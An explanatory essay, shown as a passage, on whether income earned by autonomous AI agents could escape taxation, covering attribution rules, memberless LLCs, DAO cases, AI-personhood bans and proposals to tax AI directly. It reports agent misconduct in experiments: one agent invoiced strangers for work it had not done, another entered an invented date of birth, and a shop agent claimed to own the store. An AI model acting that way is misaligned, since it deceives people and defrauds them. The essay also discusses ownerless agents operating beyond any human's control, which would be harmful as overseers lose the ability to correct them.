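# Could income earned by autonomous AI agents escape taxation and weaken the state?

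## How income is taxed and how an AI agent earns it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, accounts or money, without a person approving each step. A few agents already run shops and online businesses. Legislators wrote tax law on the assumption that a person or company is responsible for every payment, which would be hard to apply to an agent that earned money with nobody responsible for it. If much income escaped tax this way, states would have less money and therefore less power to regulate.

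### The parts of an income tax

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, defines taxes as compulsory, unrequited payments to government (*Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*, 2025). "Unrequited" means that what people get back from the state is not normally in proportion to what they pay.

An income tax has five parts: a taxpayer, a tax base, a rate, a country with a claim to the money, and a way of collecting it. For example, a freelance translator in Lisbon might bill her clients $50,000 in a year and spend $5,000 on software. She is the taxpayer, the person legally liable for the tax. The tax base, or the amount taxed, is her $45,000 profit. At a hypothetical flat rate of 20 percent, she owes $9,000. Portugal has a claim to the money because she lives there, and it collects the tax through a return she files herself.

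If any one of the five is missing, the tax brings in nothing. The problems with an AI agent begin with the first, because only someone with legal personhood (the legal capacity to own property, make contracts, sue, be sued and owe tax) can be a taxpayer. People and companies have legal personhood but software does not, so a tax on an agent's earnings has to fall on someone else.

Most people never send their income tax to the government themselves, because their employer deducts it from their pay. This is called withholding. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), the US federal government took in $2,831 billion in individual income and payroll taxes between October 2025 and April 2026, and $2,228 billion of it, or 79 percent, came through withholding. Where there is no employer, tax authorities rely on third-party reporting, in which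 banks or online platforms report what a taxpayer received. An AI agent draws no salary, so withholding by an employer, the easiest way to collect the tax, isn't available.

### Wages, profits and consumption

Governments tax wages, profits and consumption. Taxes on wages include most of the personal income tax and nearly all social security contributions, which fund pensions and similar benefits. Taxes on profits fall on what a business has left after its costs, including wages. A business that replaces its staff with something cheaper therefore pays less in wages and, if its prices don't fall, has a larger taxable profit. Taxes on consumption, such as value added tax (VAT) or the American states' sales taxes, fall on what buyers spend, whether or not the seller makes a profit.

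A country can tax income because the earner is resident there (residence) or because the income arises there (source). If the translator in Lisbon works for a client in Toronto, Portugal can tax her income because she lives there, and Canada might claim tax because the payment came from there. Tax treaties settle most such overlaps with tests of physical presence, which are awkward to apply to a seller that consists of software on rented computers.

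Economists also divide profit into a normal return and economic rent. The normal return is what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, roughly what the same money would have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Rent is anything above that. Suppose someone puts $100,000 into a café, could have earned 8 percent on it elsewhere, and makes $30,000 a year. Then $8,000 is the normal return and $22,000 is rent, perhaps because the café has the only good corner in town. The split matters for policy because the café is still worth opening if a tax takes only part of the rent, but it may never open if the tax also takes some of the $8,000.

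### Where the money comes from now

The latest year with final figures for every OECD country is 2023. The shares below come from the OECD's tables and cover taxes at all levels of government, including American state and local taxes. The OECD average is unweighted, so Estonia counts as much as the United States.

| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (%) | United States | OECD average |
| --- | --- | --- |
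| Personal income tax | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6 | 11.9 |
| Value added tax | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Other taxes on goods and services | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| Property taxes | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| All other taxes | 0.1 | 2.6 |

Total tax revenue was 25.6 percent of gross domestic product in the United States and 33.7 percent in the average OECD country. The provisional OECD average for 2024 is 34.1 percent, the highest on record. Revenue from personal income tax rose that year in 28 of the 36 countries with data. The OECD (2025) attributed the rise to governments raising effective tax rates on labour.

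Personal income tax and social security contributions together supply nearly two thirds of American tax revenue and about half of the OECD average. Corporate income tax, which would most obviously apply to a business run by an agent, supplies about a tenth. The federal government relies even more on personal income tax and social security contributions, because property and sales taxes go mostly to states and localities. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026), the federal government received $4,485 billion in the ten months to July 2026. Individual income taxes brought in $2,369 billion of that, social insurance contributions $1,523 billion, and corporate income taxes $293 billion, or under 7 percent.

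The first two figures include more than taxes on work. The individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and the profits of people who own a business directly, without a corporation. A person who ran a profitable agent in their own name would pay individual income tax on its earnings. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* puts American taxes on workers at around 84 percent of federal revenue, which is too high because it counts all of this income as pay for work. Federal revenue does depend on wages, but less than the published categories suggest.

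### What agents earned in 2026

The best-documented businesses run by AI agents belong to Andon Labs, which tests AI models by giving them real businesses to run. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by an agent called Luna that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna's duties as including hiring, managing inventory, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. Human staff greet customers and restock shelves.

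The shop has lost money. Its balance fell from $100,000 at the start to $60,000 by September, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter also found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. The same round-up quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," and described the AI as having a checklist. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that humans reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

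In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna's voice interface produced the sentence "I own and operate Andon Market." Whether Luna operates the shop is arguable, but it does not legally own it, and ownership is what matters for tax. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease and supplied the corporate credit card, and Andon Labs formally employs the staff, as Fortune (2026) reported. Had the shop made a profit, the profit would have belonged to Andon Labs. In the following sections, "deployer" means the person or company that sets an agent running and has a claim on what it earns, as Andon Labs does here.

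Agents have done better with vending machines. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven in the offices of AI companies and their neighbours. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while humans restocked the machines for a fee. The early agents gave goods away and turned down good deals. By the end of 2025 the best models could run a machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account. The shop and a café in Stockholm were still losing money in September 2026 because of rent and staff costs. A vending machine in an office has few such costs, and its customers work nearby.

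Selling online is closer to what most people imagine when they think of an agent earning its own living. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs started 15 internet businesses, five each for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and let them run for 77 hours. Each had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports 12 sales, $825.91 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, excluding computing costs. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra made none but ranked first because it spent so little that its average loss was the smallest. The rules allowed no human help, though Astra requested it 21 times and the models passed some tasks to a person. Sign-up forms were one obstacle, and Gemini twice entered an invented date of birth, which Claude refused to do.

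One of Claude's five businesses, "Translated by Tomorrow", sold translations. *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' page on the test, lists it with one sale and a loss of $104. Given the revenue Faisal reports for Claude's two best sellers, that sale brought in at most about $45.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher experiment with worse results. Researchers gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them alone for 72 hours. The agents earned no revenue and ran up about $2,800 in charges for the models and $360 in other spending. One agent, running on the model Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers voided the invoices at once. Several agents were idle for most of the three days.

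The sums that agents have earned without close human help are too small to matter to any tax authority for now, but that may change. When Andon Labs began building its simulated vending business in late 2024, models struggled to string several actions together. On the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ends a simulated year with an average of $15,515 in the bank. Simulated customers are evidently easier to please than real ones, but models improved a lot between late 2024 and late 2026. In September, Andon Labs also opened a waiting list for outsiders to use Pion, the platform that gives its agents email, phone and banking.

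### Three kinds of agent business

For tax, what matters most is who stands behind the agent. Three cases recur in the sections that follow.

1. **An agent run by a known company.** Andon Market is one. The company has an address, staff and a bank account, and the agent is a tool it uses, however much the agent decides. Every well-documented agent business belongs here or close to it.
2. **An agent running a company with no human staff.** Here the company exists on a register and may have a single shareholder, but the agent does all the work. The 15 online businesses come near this: none had employees, and each had its own bank account. They were also three-day tests with Andon Labs' money behind them. A lasting, profitable company of this kind is technically plausible, and so far hypothetical.
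3. **An ownerless agent.** This agent keeps earning although nobody can show that any person or company owns or controls it. It is hypothetical too, so far as the public record goes.

An agent could become ownerless by accident if its deployer died or the company behind it dissolved while the agent went on selling and paying its own bills. A deployer who wanted to stay hidden could also make an agent appear ownerless by having it collect its earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet. Such a wallet is an account on a shared public ledger, controlled by whoever holds a secret key, and a person or a program can create one without a bank or an identity check. The agent would still have an owner, who may well owe tax, but the authorities could not prove who it was, so the result for the tax collector would be much the same as if there were no owner.

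The main obstacle at present is money. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs test each used about $400 of computing in three days, more than the $300 they started with, and the researchers paid for it. An ownerless agent would have to cover that bill from its own sales or stop running.

### An agent that sells translations

Taxes are easier to compare when they are applied to the same business, such as a hypothetical agent that sells translations online. Customers in ten countries pay it $1,000,000 a year. It spends $400,000 on computing and has no employees, which leaves a profit of $600,000. These figures are invented, and no agent is known to have sold nearly this much unaided.

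At an illustrative rate of 20 percent, a tax on wages would raise nothing from this business, and a tax on profits would raise $120,000. If every customer were a private person, a consumption tax at the same rate would raise $200,000, even if computing costs doubled and wiped out most of the profit.

Most of the $600,000 is probably rent. If the deployer spent $500,000 building the agent and could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, the normal return is $40,000 and the other $560,000 is rent. The rent might not last, because rivals can copy a translation agent more easily than a corner café. As they cut their prices, the rent would pass to customers, or to whoever sells computing power if that stays scarce. The tax base would move with the rent, possibly to another country.

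If a known company is behind the agent, the $600,000 in the example is that company's profit. If a staffless company is behind it, the money belongs to an entity that may be little more than an entry in a register. If the agent has no owner, the money is in a wallet and the tax authority has no named owner to bill.

### Two separate worries

The claim that AI will escape taxation can mean two things. The agent's own income could go untaxed, with no state collecting its share of the $600,000. Or states could lose the taxes on workers whom agents replace, because the translators who used to do the job no longer have wages to tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on matching taxes to AI's various harms, finds both concerns in the older literature on robots, where some scholars asked whether a robot could be a taxable person and others asked how to cope with shrinking revenue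 from taxes on labour.

A state can lose wage taxes even when all of the income from AI agents is taxed, and agent income can also go untaxed without any loss of wage taxes. Transformer cites the software company Salesforce, which let 4,000 customer support workers go because of productivity gains from AI agents. Salesforce is very easy for a tax authority to find, and any extra profit shows up in its accounts, but the income tax and social security contributions on those 4,000 salaries stop unless the workers find other jobs. An ownerless agent selling something no human ever sold would not reduce wage tax revenue, but its income might never appear on a tax return.

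## Who owes the tax when an agent earns money today

Whoever deploys an agent normally owns its earnings and owes the tax on them. This rule covers every agent business known to have made money so far. It is harder to apply to a company with no people in it, and it may not cover an agent with no owner.

### Whose income it is

American law starts with a very broad definition of income, taxing "all income from whatever source derived". *Can AI be taxed?* (Jones and Cohen, 2020) lists the statute's examples, which include pay for services, business profits, rents and royalties. A customer's payment for a translation is income whether a person or a program did the translating.

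That makes the money taxable but doesn't settle who pays. The leading case is *Lucas v. Earl*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1930. Guy Earl and his wife had signed a contract in 1901 under which everything either of them earned belonged to both, so he argued that half of his salary was hers. Because higher incomes face higher rates, splitting the salary would have cut the couple's tax. The Court assumed that the contract was valid but held that he owed tax on the whole salary because he had earned it.

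In *Corliss v. Bowers*, decided the same year, a man put assets in a trust that paid its income to his wife, but he kept the power to cancel the trust. The Court held that he owed tax on that income because he could have taken it back at any time. Similarly, a landlord who gives away the rent but keeps the building still owes tax on the rent.

The deployer is more like the building's owner than like Guy Earl, because the deployer owns or rents the agent and does little of the work. If the deployer of the translation agent told it to send its earnings to a cousin's account, the deployer would still owe the tax. The same would probably be true if the deployer announced that the agent now worked for itself but kept the password to its wallet.

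Britain reaches the same result by statute. Under section 8 of the Income Tax (Trading and Other Income) Act 2005, tax on the profits of a trade is owed by "the person receiving or entitled to the profits", even if that person did none of the work. Companies pay corporation tax on their profits under separate rules.

Jones and Cohen, two American tax lawyers, doubted that this would be enough. They accepted that the law could tax an AI's owner but warned that the owner "might not practically be identifiable". One of their reasons was that software may rewrite itself so many times that nobody can trace it back to its creator. That seems irrelevant to income tax, because the tax authority needs to identify who is entitled to the money, which it can do without knowing who wrote the code. Their worry is more convincing when nobody admits to being entitled to the money.

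### The argument that existing rules are enough

An agent usually depends on several businesses. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI develops the model, a cloud company supplies the computers, and the deployer sells the service. Each has some connection to the income, so each might seem to owe part of the tax.

Plowgian, Pepper and two colleagues, all tax advisers at the accounting firm KPMG, examined this supply chain in *No Need to Reboot*, published in the journal *Tax Notes Federal* in March 2026. They describe three ways of selling access to a model. A cloud company can sell its own model, resell someone else's, or host a model whose developer sells directly to the customer. Businesses already sell ordinary online software in all three ways, and the US Treasury issued final regulations on such digital and cloud transactions in January 2025. The paper concludes that the same framework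 can handle generative AI.

Under their approach, the $400,000 that the translation agent's deployer spends on computing is revenue for the cloud company and the model's developer, and each owes tax on its profit from that revenue. The remaining $600,000 is the deployer's. Plowgian and colleagues also point out that customers do not change a model when they give it instructions, such as a persona (a set of standing instructions) for translating documents. The developer has therefore sold the use of a tool and has no claim on the profit from the translations.

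They do find difficulties, mostly in deciding what kind of transaction has taken place. For example, the digital-content regulations cover copyrighted material, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The answer can affect how and where a payment is taxed, but one company is still paying another.

The authors say a robot "does not earn income", so any tax on it must fall on the corporation or individual that owns it. They say proposals to treat AI agents as persons for tax purposes address problems that "have not arisen and are not certain to arise". A later section covers these proposals.

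This argument is convincing for the agents of 2026. Andon Labs, for example, is the obvious taxpayer for its shop. But the argument only works if there is ultimately an owner behind the agent. It also focuses on companies that sell access to AI, which are among the easiest taxpayers in the world to find.

### A company with no people in it

A US corporation owes 21 percent of its profit in federal tax. If a corporation owned the translation agent, it would owe $126,000 on its $600,000 profit, whether a human board ran the corporation or the agent made every decision.

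Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has taken the idea of a company run by software as far as it will go. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a company with no human owners or managers at all. He used the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form. The owners of an LLC are its "members", and they set its internal rules in a private contract called an operating agreement. His method has four steps:

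1. A founder registers an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the LLC is, and the operating agreement turns the software's decisions into the LLC's decisions.

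Lawyers disagree about step 4. Several states based their LLC laws on a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern noticed that the 90-day rule isn't on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot override, so a founder could write an agreement that lets the LLC continue forever without members.

Matt Scherer, a lawyer, thinks courts would refuse to go along with this. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) sets out his objections and answers them. Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in his view an LLC that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that elsewhere the New York statute lets some LLCs survive for a time with no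 members. Virginia's law even provides for LLCs that start with no members.

Bayern's argument about definitions is the stronger one. But his examples are mostly of short gaps, such as the weeks after a parent's death when the children may decide whether to take over a family LLC. A judge could accept such a gap and still reject one designed to be permanent. No court is known to have ruled on an LLC set up by Bayern's method.

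A founder who feared such a ruling could avoid step 4. Bayern describes a version with two LLCs, in which the founder makes each a member of the other and then resigns from both, so that each LLC's only member is the other LLC. The founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and each paid a small sum to join, in which any new decision requires the agreement of 990. Twenty have promised to vote no, so the software would go on running the business unless a court intervened.

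Bayern adds that one cooperative state would be enough, because American states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. Operating agreements are also private, so an outsider might never learn that an LLC had no members. The founder could also name a false member.

### What the tax authority would lose

None of this exempts the LLC from tax. Bayern himself says that a memberless LLC remains subject to outside regulation. But the tax rules have a gap that benefits such an LLC.

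By default, the United States doesn't tax an LLC as a corporation. If the LLC has one member, the Treasury's rules ignore the company and treat its income as the member's. If it has two or more, the rules treat it as a partnership, and each member owes tax on a share of the profit. The rules have no default for an LLC with no members. In the version with two LLCs, where each is the other's only member, the income of each would be treated as the other's. An LLC can choose to be taxed as a corporation, and a careful founder would make that choice before leaving. If the founder didn't, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would probably argue that the LLC should count as a corporation anyway, and it might well win.

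Even if it did win, or the founder had chosen corporate tax from the start, the company would owe its $126,000 but the state would still miss out on the tax that shareholders pay. An ordinary corporation would have $474,000 left after corporate tax. If it paid all of that to a high-earning American shareholder, the shareholder would owe up to 23.8 percent, or about $113,000, bringing the total tax to roughly $239,000.

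| Federal tax on a $600,000 profit | With a shareholder | With no shareholder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate income tax | $126,000 | $126,000 |
| Tax on the dividend, at the top rate | $113,000 | $0 |
| Total | $239,000 | $126,000 |

The state would therefore collect a little over half as much. Something similar already happens when a charity owns the shares, because charities generally pay no tax on dividends. A shareholder can also put off the tax for years if the company pays no dividend.

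Losing the officers could matter more. An officer must sign a US corporation's tax return under penalty of perjury, and an officer who deliberately fails to file can go to prison. A company run only by an agent has no officer to sign the return or be prosecuted. The IRS could still calculate the tax and seize the company's bank account, if it knew about the company and the account, but it couldn't use the threat of prison to make an officer file. The founder may still be liable because, as Bayern points out, an LLC doesn't protect people from liability for their own wrongdoing. Someone who built the company to evade tax could presumably face charges.

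### Who is behind the company

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted that Bayern's method would work and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) gave that name to legal entities that no human controls, and argued that they would be most successful in crime because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. Most of the article is about dangers far worse than unpaid tax, including an algorithm that arranges assassinations, but the features of company law that worry him would also help an agent avoid tax.

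LoPucki argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that a company could quickly switch jurisdictions to avoid unwanted rules. American states compete for registration fees, which gives them a reason to ask few questions, and most sold companies to anonymous owners. As a result, he wrote, governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they create, and so cannot tell which ones have no human in control.

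Congress tried to end that anonymity in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their human owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report. LoPucki's complaint therefore still applied to the companies he had in mind.

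European countries require more information from companies. EU countries keep records of companies' human owners, although the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to them in 2022. Britain publishes the names of people with significant control over a company, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors and owners to prove their identity. Every British company must also have at least one human director. That director could be a stranger who does whatever the agent recommends, but the tax authority would have a person it could contact and fine.

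### What happened to organizations run by code

Courts have not yet had to decide who is responsible for a company run by an AI agent, but they have faced a similar question with decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that pools money and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger that records cryptocurrency. Its members usually vote with digital tokens. Many DAOs never registered as companies, and some of their founders hoped this would leave regulators with nobody to sue.

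Under ordinary US state law, people who run a business together for profit form a partnership even if they never sign anything. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that a DAO's token holders were partners. As partners, they would each owe tax on a share of the DAO's profit, even if it had not paid any of it out.

The best-known case involves Ooki DAO, the successor to bZx DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued it in September 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. Nobody came to defend it. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone appearing in court would have been identified as a member and might have become personally liable. In June 2023 the judge ruled against the DAO by default.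 The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading bans. The order also required the companies that hosted the DAO's website and registered its domain name to help take the site down.

Before ruling against the DAO, the court had to decide that it could be sued. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *CFTC wins default judgment against Ooki DAO*, the court found that the DAO was an unincorporated association. The law that the CFTC enforces counts associations as "persons". The federal tax code's definition of "person" also includes associations, along with partnerships, companies and trusts. An organization can therefore be a taxpayer without ever having registered.

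That means leaving an agent's business unregistered is not enough to escape tax in law. But an association consists of people, and an agent working alone has no equivalent of Ooki DAO's token holders. Winning a judgment also doesn't guarantee that the money will be collected. The CFTC could at least have Ooki DAO's website removed, which may have hurt the DAO more than the fine.

By contrast, Wyoming's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) lets a founder register a DAO as a special kind of LLC and describe it as "algorithmically managed". The DAO must have at least one member when it is formed. Under *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109*, members share control with any smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain), which must be updatable. *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114* dissolves a DAO if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person".

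Wyoming did more than any other state to welcome companies run by code, but it ruled out the kind Bayern describes, at least in this form. A founder could still try an ordinary Wyoming LLC, which falls under a separate statute based on the model LLC statute.

Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit DAOs in 2024, based on the unincorporated association. Byrne (2024), in *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section*, explains that associations of the traditional English kind file nothing with the government and begin and end as their members wish. A tax authority that wants to know which organizations exist would probably prefer the LLC, which must register with the state.

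### Laws that deny AI personhood

While Wyoming was changing its company law to accommodate algorithms, other states were moving to bar AI from legal personhood. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022. By September 2026, four had become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849*, summarizes the Tennessee law as clarifying that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. The bill became law in April 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and that an animal-rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has challenged Utah's law in court. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor said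 the aim was to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI.

These laws don't make an agent's income tax-free, because AI had no legal personhood before them and its income already belonged to someone else. If anything, they reinforce that rule, since a deployer in one of these states cannot claim that the agent earned the money for itself. But they would hinder a state that later wanted to tax the AI directly.

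The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would bar an AI from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Everything the AI generated would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives.

That rule would be useful for an agent with no obvious owner because it would always identify at least one, but it could identify several. If the translation agent's deployer disappeared, the company that developed the model and the company that hosted it might each count as the owner of the translation business and owe the tax on $600,000. The bill has no method for choosing between them.

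Missouri's *HB 1746* has a different weakness. It would assign an AI's assets to a responsible human or to "a legally recognized organization", and an LLC with no members would qualify if the law recognized it. If an AI caused significant harm, a court could hold the owners of a deliberately underfunded AI company liable for the damage, but the sponsor probably didn't intend "harm" to include unpaid taxes.

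Both bills would also void the appointment of an AI as a director, officer or manager. That would apply to a company that named its agent chief executive, but it might not apply to Bayern's LLC, because the founder never appoints the software to a position. The operating agreement makes the software's decisions binding instead. The four laws already in force don't address the question, and AI Frontiers suggests that a corporation run by agents might still be possible.

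### When there is no owner

In *We're putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) expects that agents will eventually create further agents, many of which will have no human or corporate owner. The attribution rule would then have nobody to assign their income to. He also expects people to disown their agents deliberately. "Why own an AI and pay taxes", he asks, when you could program it to do your bidding, give up ownership and enjoy its services tax-free?

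Giving up ownership is harder than he suggests. If a deployer dies, the agent passes to the estate, which is itself a taxpayer. If an American corporation dissolves, its shareholders receive whatever is left after its debts are paid. In England, the property of a dissolved company passes to the Crown, so the state could claim all of the agent's $600,000 instead of a share of it. If an agent creates other agents, its owner would normally have a good claim to what they earn, much as a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calves.

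A person who renounces an agent but still directs it closely resembles the husband in *Corliss v. Bowers*, who gave away the income but could take it back. If the agent's earnings came back to that person, a court would probably find that the person owed tax on them. Renouncing the agent works better as a way to avoid tax when no money comes back. Cowen's example is an agent that runs much of its former owner's business and life, answering emails and improving software. Those services have a value, but nobody pays for them. He notes that tax authorities already struggle to tax favors swapped between neighbors, and agents could swap favors on a much larger scale.

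The remaining case is an agent whose former owner has given it up, or has hidden too well to be found. In 2014, Bayern described such a program, which would sell a digital service for bitcoin and pay for its own computing with the proceeds, without a bank account or a company. He thought some programmers might release one for the technical challenge. Under present law, it isn't clear that anyone would owe tax on its profit.

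The translation agent spends $400,000 a year on computing, which somebody has to supply. If a person pays that bill, that person very likely controls the agent and should be treated as its deployer. If the agent pays the bill itself, a legislature could make the supplier liable for the tax, because the supplier is still a business with a name and an address. The order against Ooki DAO extended to the companies that kept its website running, and Bayern suggested that people who keep a dangerous autonomous system going could be liable for the injuries it causes. These are only partial precedents, since neither goes as far as making a supplier pay a customer's income tax, so the legislature would have to pass a new law.

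It would also have to decide how much the supplier owed. A cloud company can see that a customer spends $400,000 on computing but not that the customer makes a $600,000 profit. To raise the $126,000 that a corporation would have paid in tax on that profit, it would have to add 31.5 percent to the agent's computing bill, and an agent that made no profit would pay the same surcharge. A large American cloud company would have little choice but to collect the money, but some ownerless agents would avoid the surcharge by running a freely downloadable model on computers in a country with no such law and paying for them in cryptocurrency.

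## Proposals to make the AI system itself a taxpayer

If an AI agent could owe tax itself, the government would not have to identify its owner or tax its cloud provider instead. Tax scholars have discussed this since at least 2017, but they disagree about which AI systems should qualify as taxpayers. Some want to tax income that would otherwise belong to nobody. The most detailed proposal would instead tax well-known products such as ChatGPT at rates that depend on how much harm they do.

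### Corporations as the model

Supporters often point to corporations, which are legal persons although nobody thinks they have minds. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, traces their separate personhood to the University of Bologna during the Black Death. The university was legally a corporation of its teachers, and someone asked what would happen to it if they all died at once. The teachers did not want their privileges to return to the pope or the emperor, so the university came to count as a person separate from its members.

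Corporations acquired their legal powers piecemeal. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) describes early American corporations that could own land indefinitely and sign contracts. At various points in the 1800s, the law treated corporations as unable to commit crimes, owe damages for injuries or own other corporations. Today they can do all three, but they still lack some of the constitutional protections of people. By the same logic, a legislature could let an AI hold a bank account and owe tax without giving it any other right.

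One weakness of the comparison is that an AI agent acts without a human officeholder. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, looked at two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf (an Islamic charitable endowment). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she observes that they all acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. If an AI agent became a taxpayer, someone would still have to answer the tax authority's letters, so the law would probably have to require a human representative as well.

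### Oberson's "electronic ability to pay"

Most income taxes follow the principle that people should contribute according to their ability to pay. A machine that owns nothing has no such ability. Oberson (2017), in *Taxing Robots?*, argued that if the law gave robots legal personality, they might acquire an "electronic ability to pay", which tax law could then recognize.

Xavier Oberson, a tax professor at the University of Geneva, wrote about taxing robots while the European Parliament was debating "electronic personhood" for them. A draft report from one of Parliament's committees suggested looking into a tax on robots' work, but Parliament dropped the idea from the resolution it adopted in February 2017. In the OECD Yearbook's *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps* (2017), Oberson called for a definition of "robot" that would include bots and other software.

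His short December 2024 article, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (not the 2026 paper of the same title mentioned earlier), proposes two stages. Companies would first pay a tax for using AI in place of workers, and AI systems might become taxpayers later. To qualify, a system would need autonomy, identification, human control and a "separate patrimony", meaning assets and debts of its own.

The translation agent would fail this test today because its money belongs to its deployer. The deployer could fix that if the law allowed an agent to own an account. But an ownerless agent could never meet the requirement of human control, so Oberson's conditions exclude the one kind of agent for which no other taxpayer exists.

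### An AI treated as an individual

*Spiritus Ex Machina* (2019), by Lucas de Lima Carvalho of the Brazilian Institute for Tax Law, is about almost exactly that kind of agent. It defines autonomous AI as a system that can perform tasks associated with human intelligence "and beyond", that no human controls directly or indirectly, and that has full managerial power over its own actions and resources. Humans might be able to contain such a system but not control it. If someone profits from an AI, owns its assets and can stop it, de Lima Carvalho regards that person as in control, so the AI isn't autonomous. His definition therefore excludes every agent business known to have made money so far.

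He sees two problems with taxing an AI that does qualify. One is "disappearing income", which legally goes to no one because the AI is not a person. The other is "powerlessness to tax", which arises because the AI isn't resident anywhere.

For the first problem, he would give the AI a legal personality for tax and treat it as an individual rather than a company. He defended this choice in Wolters Kluwer's blog series *The International Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AAI)*, in reply to a question from Oberson. He argued that lawmakers invented companies to separate a business's assets and debts from those of its human owners, and an autonomous AI has no human owners. As an individual, the AI could count as the ultimate owner of a company, and a business that hired it would withhold tax from its pay as it might for a human contractor. The AI would also get the constitutional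 rights of taxpayers, which in Brazil include protection from excessive taxation, and de Lima Carvalho admits that this is troublesome.

Copying could be a bigger problem. In 2026, a single American owes no federal income tax on the first $16,100 of pay. If each AI had the same allowance, the translation agent could split its business among 40 copies of itself, each making $15,000, and the $600,000 would be tax-free. *Lucas v. Earl* would not prevent this, because the copies would have earned their shares, unlike Guy Earl's wife. A legislature could give AI systems no allowance and a flat rate, but it would be taxing them much like companies.

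For the second problem, de Lima Carvalho proposes a two-step test of residence. An AI with a primary place of business would be resident there. His example is an AI that runs a single factory making robotic bees. An AI spread over servers around the world would be resident in a "single virtual jurisdiction", a fictional country that collects no tax. Real countries would tax the AI's income where it arises, ideally under common rules.

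In the second part of the series, the tax scholar Leopoldo Parada asked whether this would encourage countries to tax such an AI more heavily, and several times over. De Lima Carvalho (2019) answered that it would, and expects some countries to tax the AI's revenue at high rates and a few to confiscate all its income. Even a moderate tax on revenue can be severe. A 20 percent tax on the translation agent's sales would take a third of its profit, or all of it if the agent's computing costs doubled.

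### A tax that rises with harm

Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, and his three co-authors want to make AI systems taxpayers even when the systems have owners. They want to use the tax as a form of regulation. Avi-Yonah tells his students that the US tax code needs only about 150 of its roughly 5,000 pages to raise and redistribute money, and that the rest exist to influence what people do.

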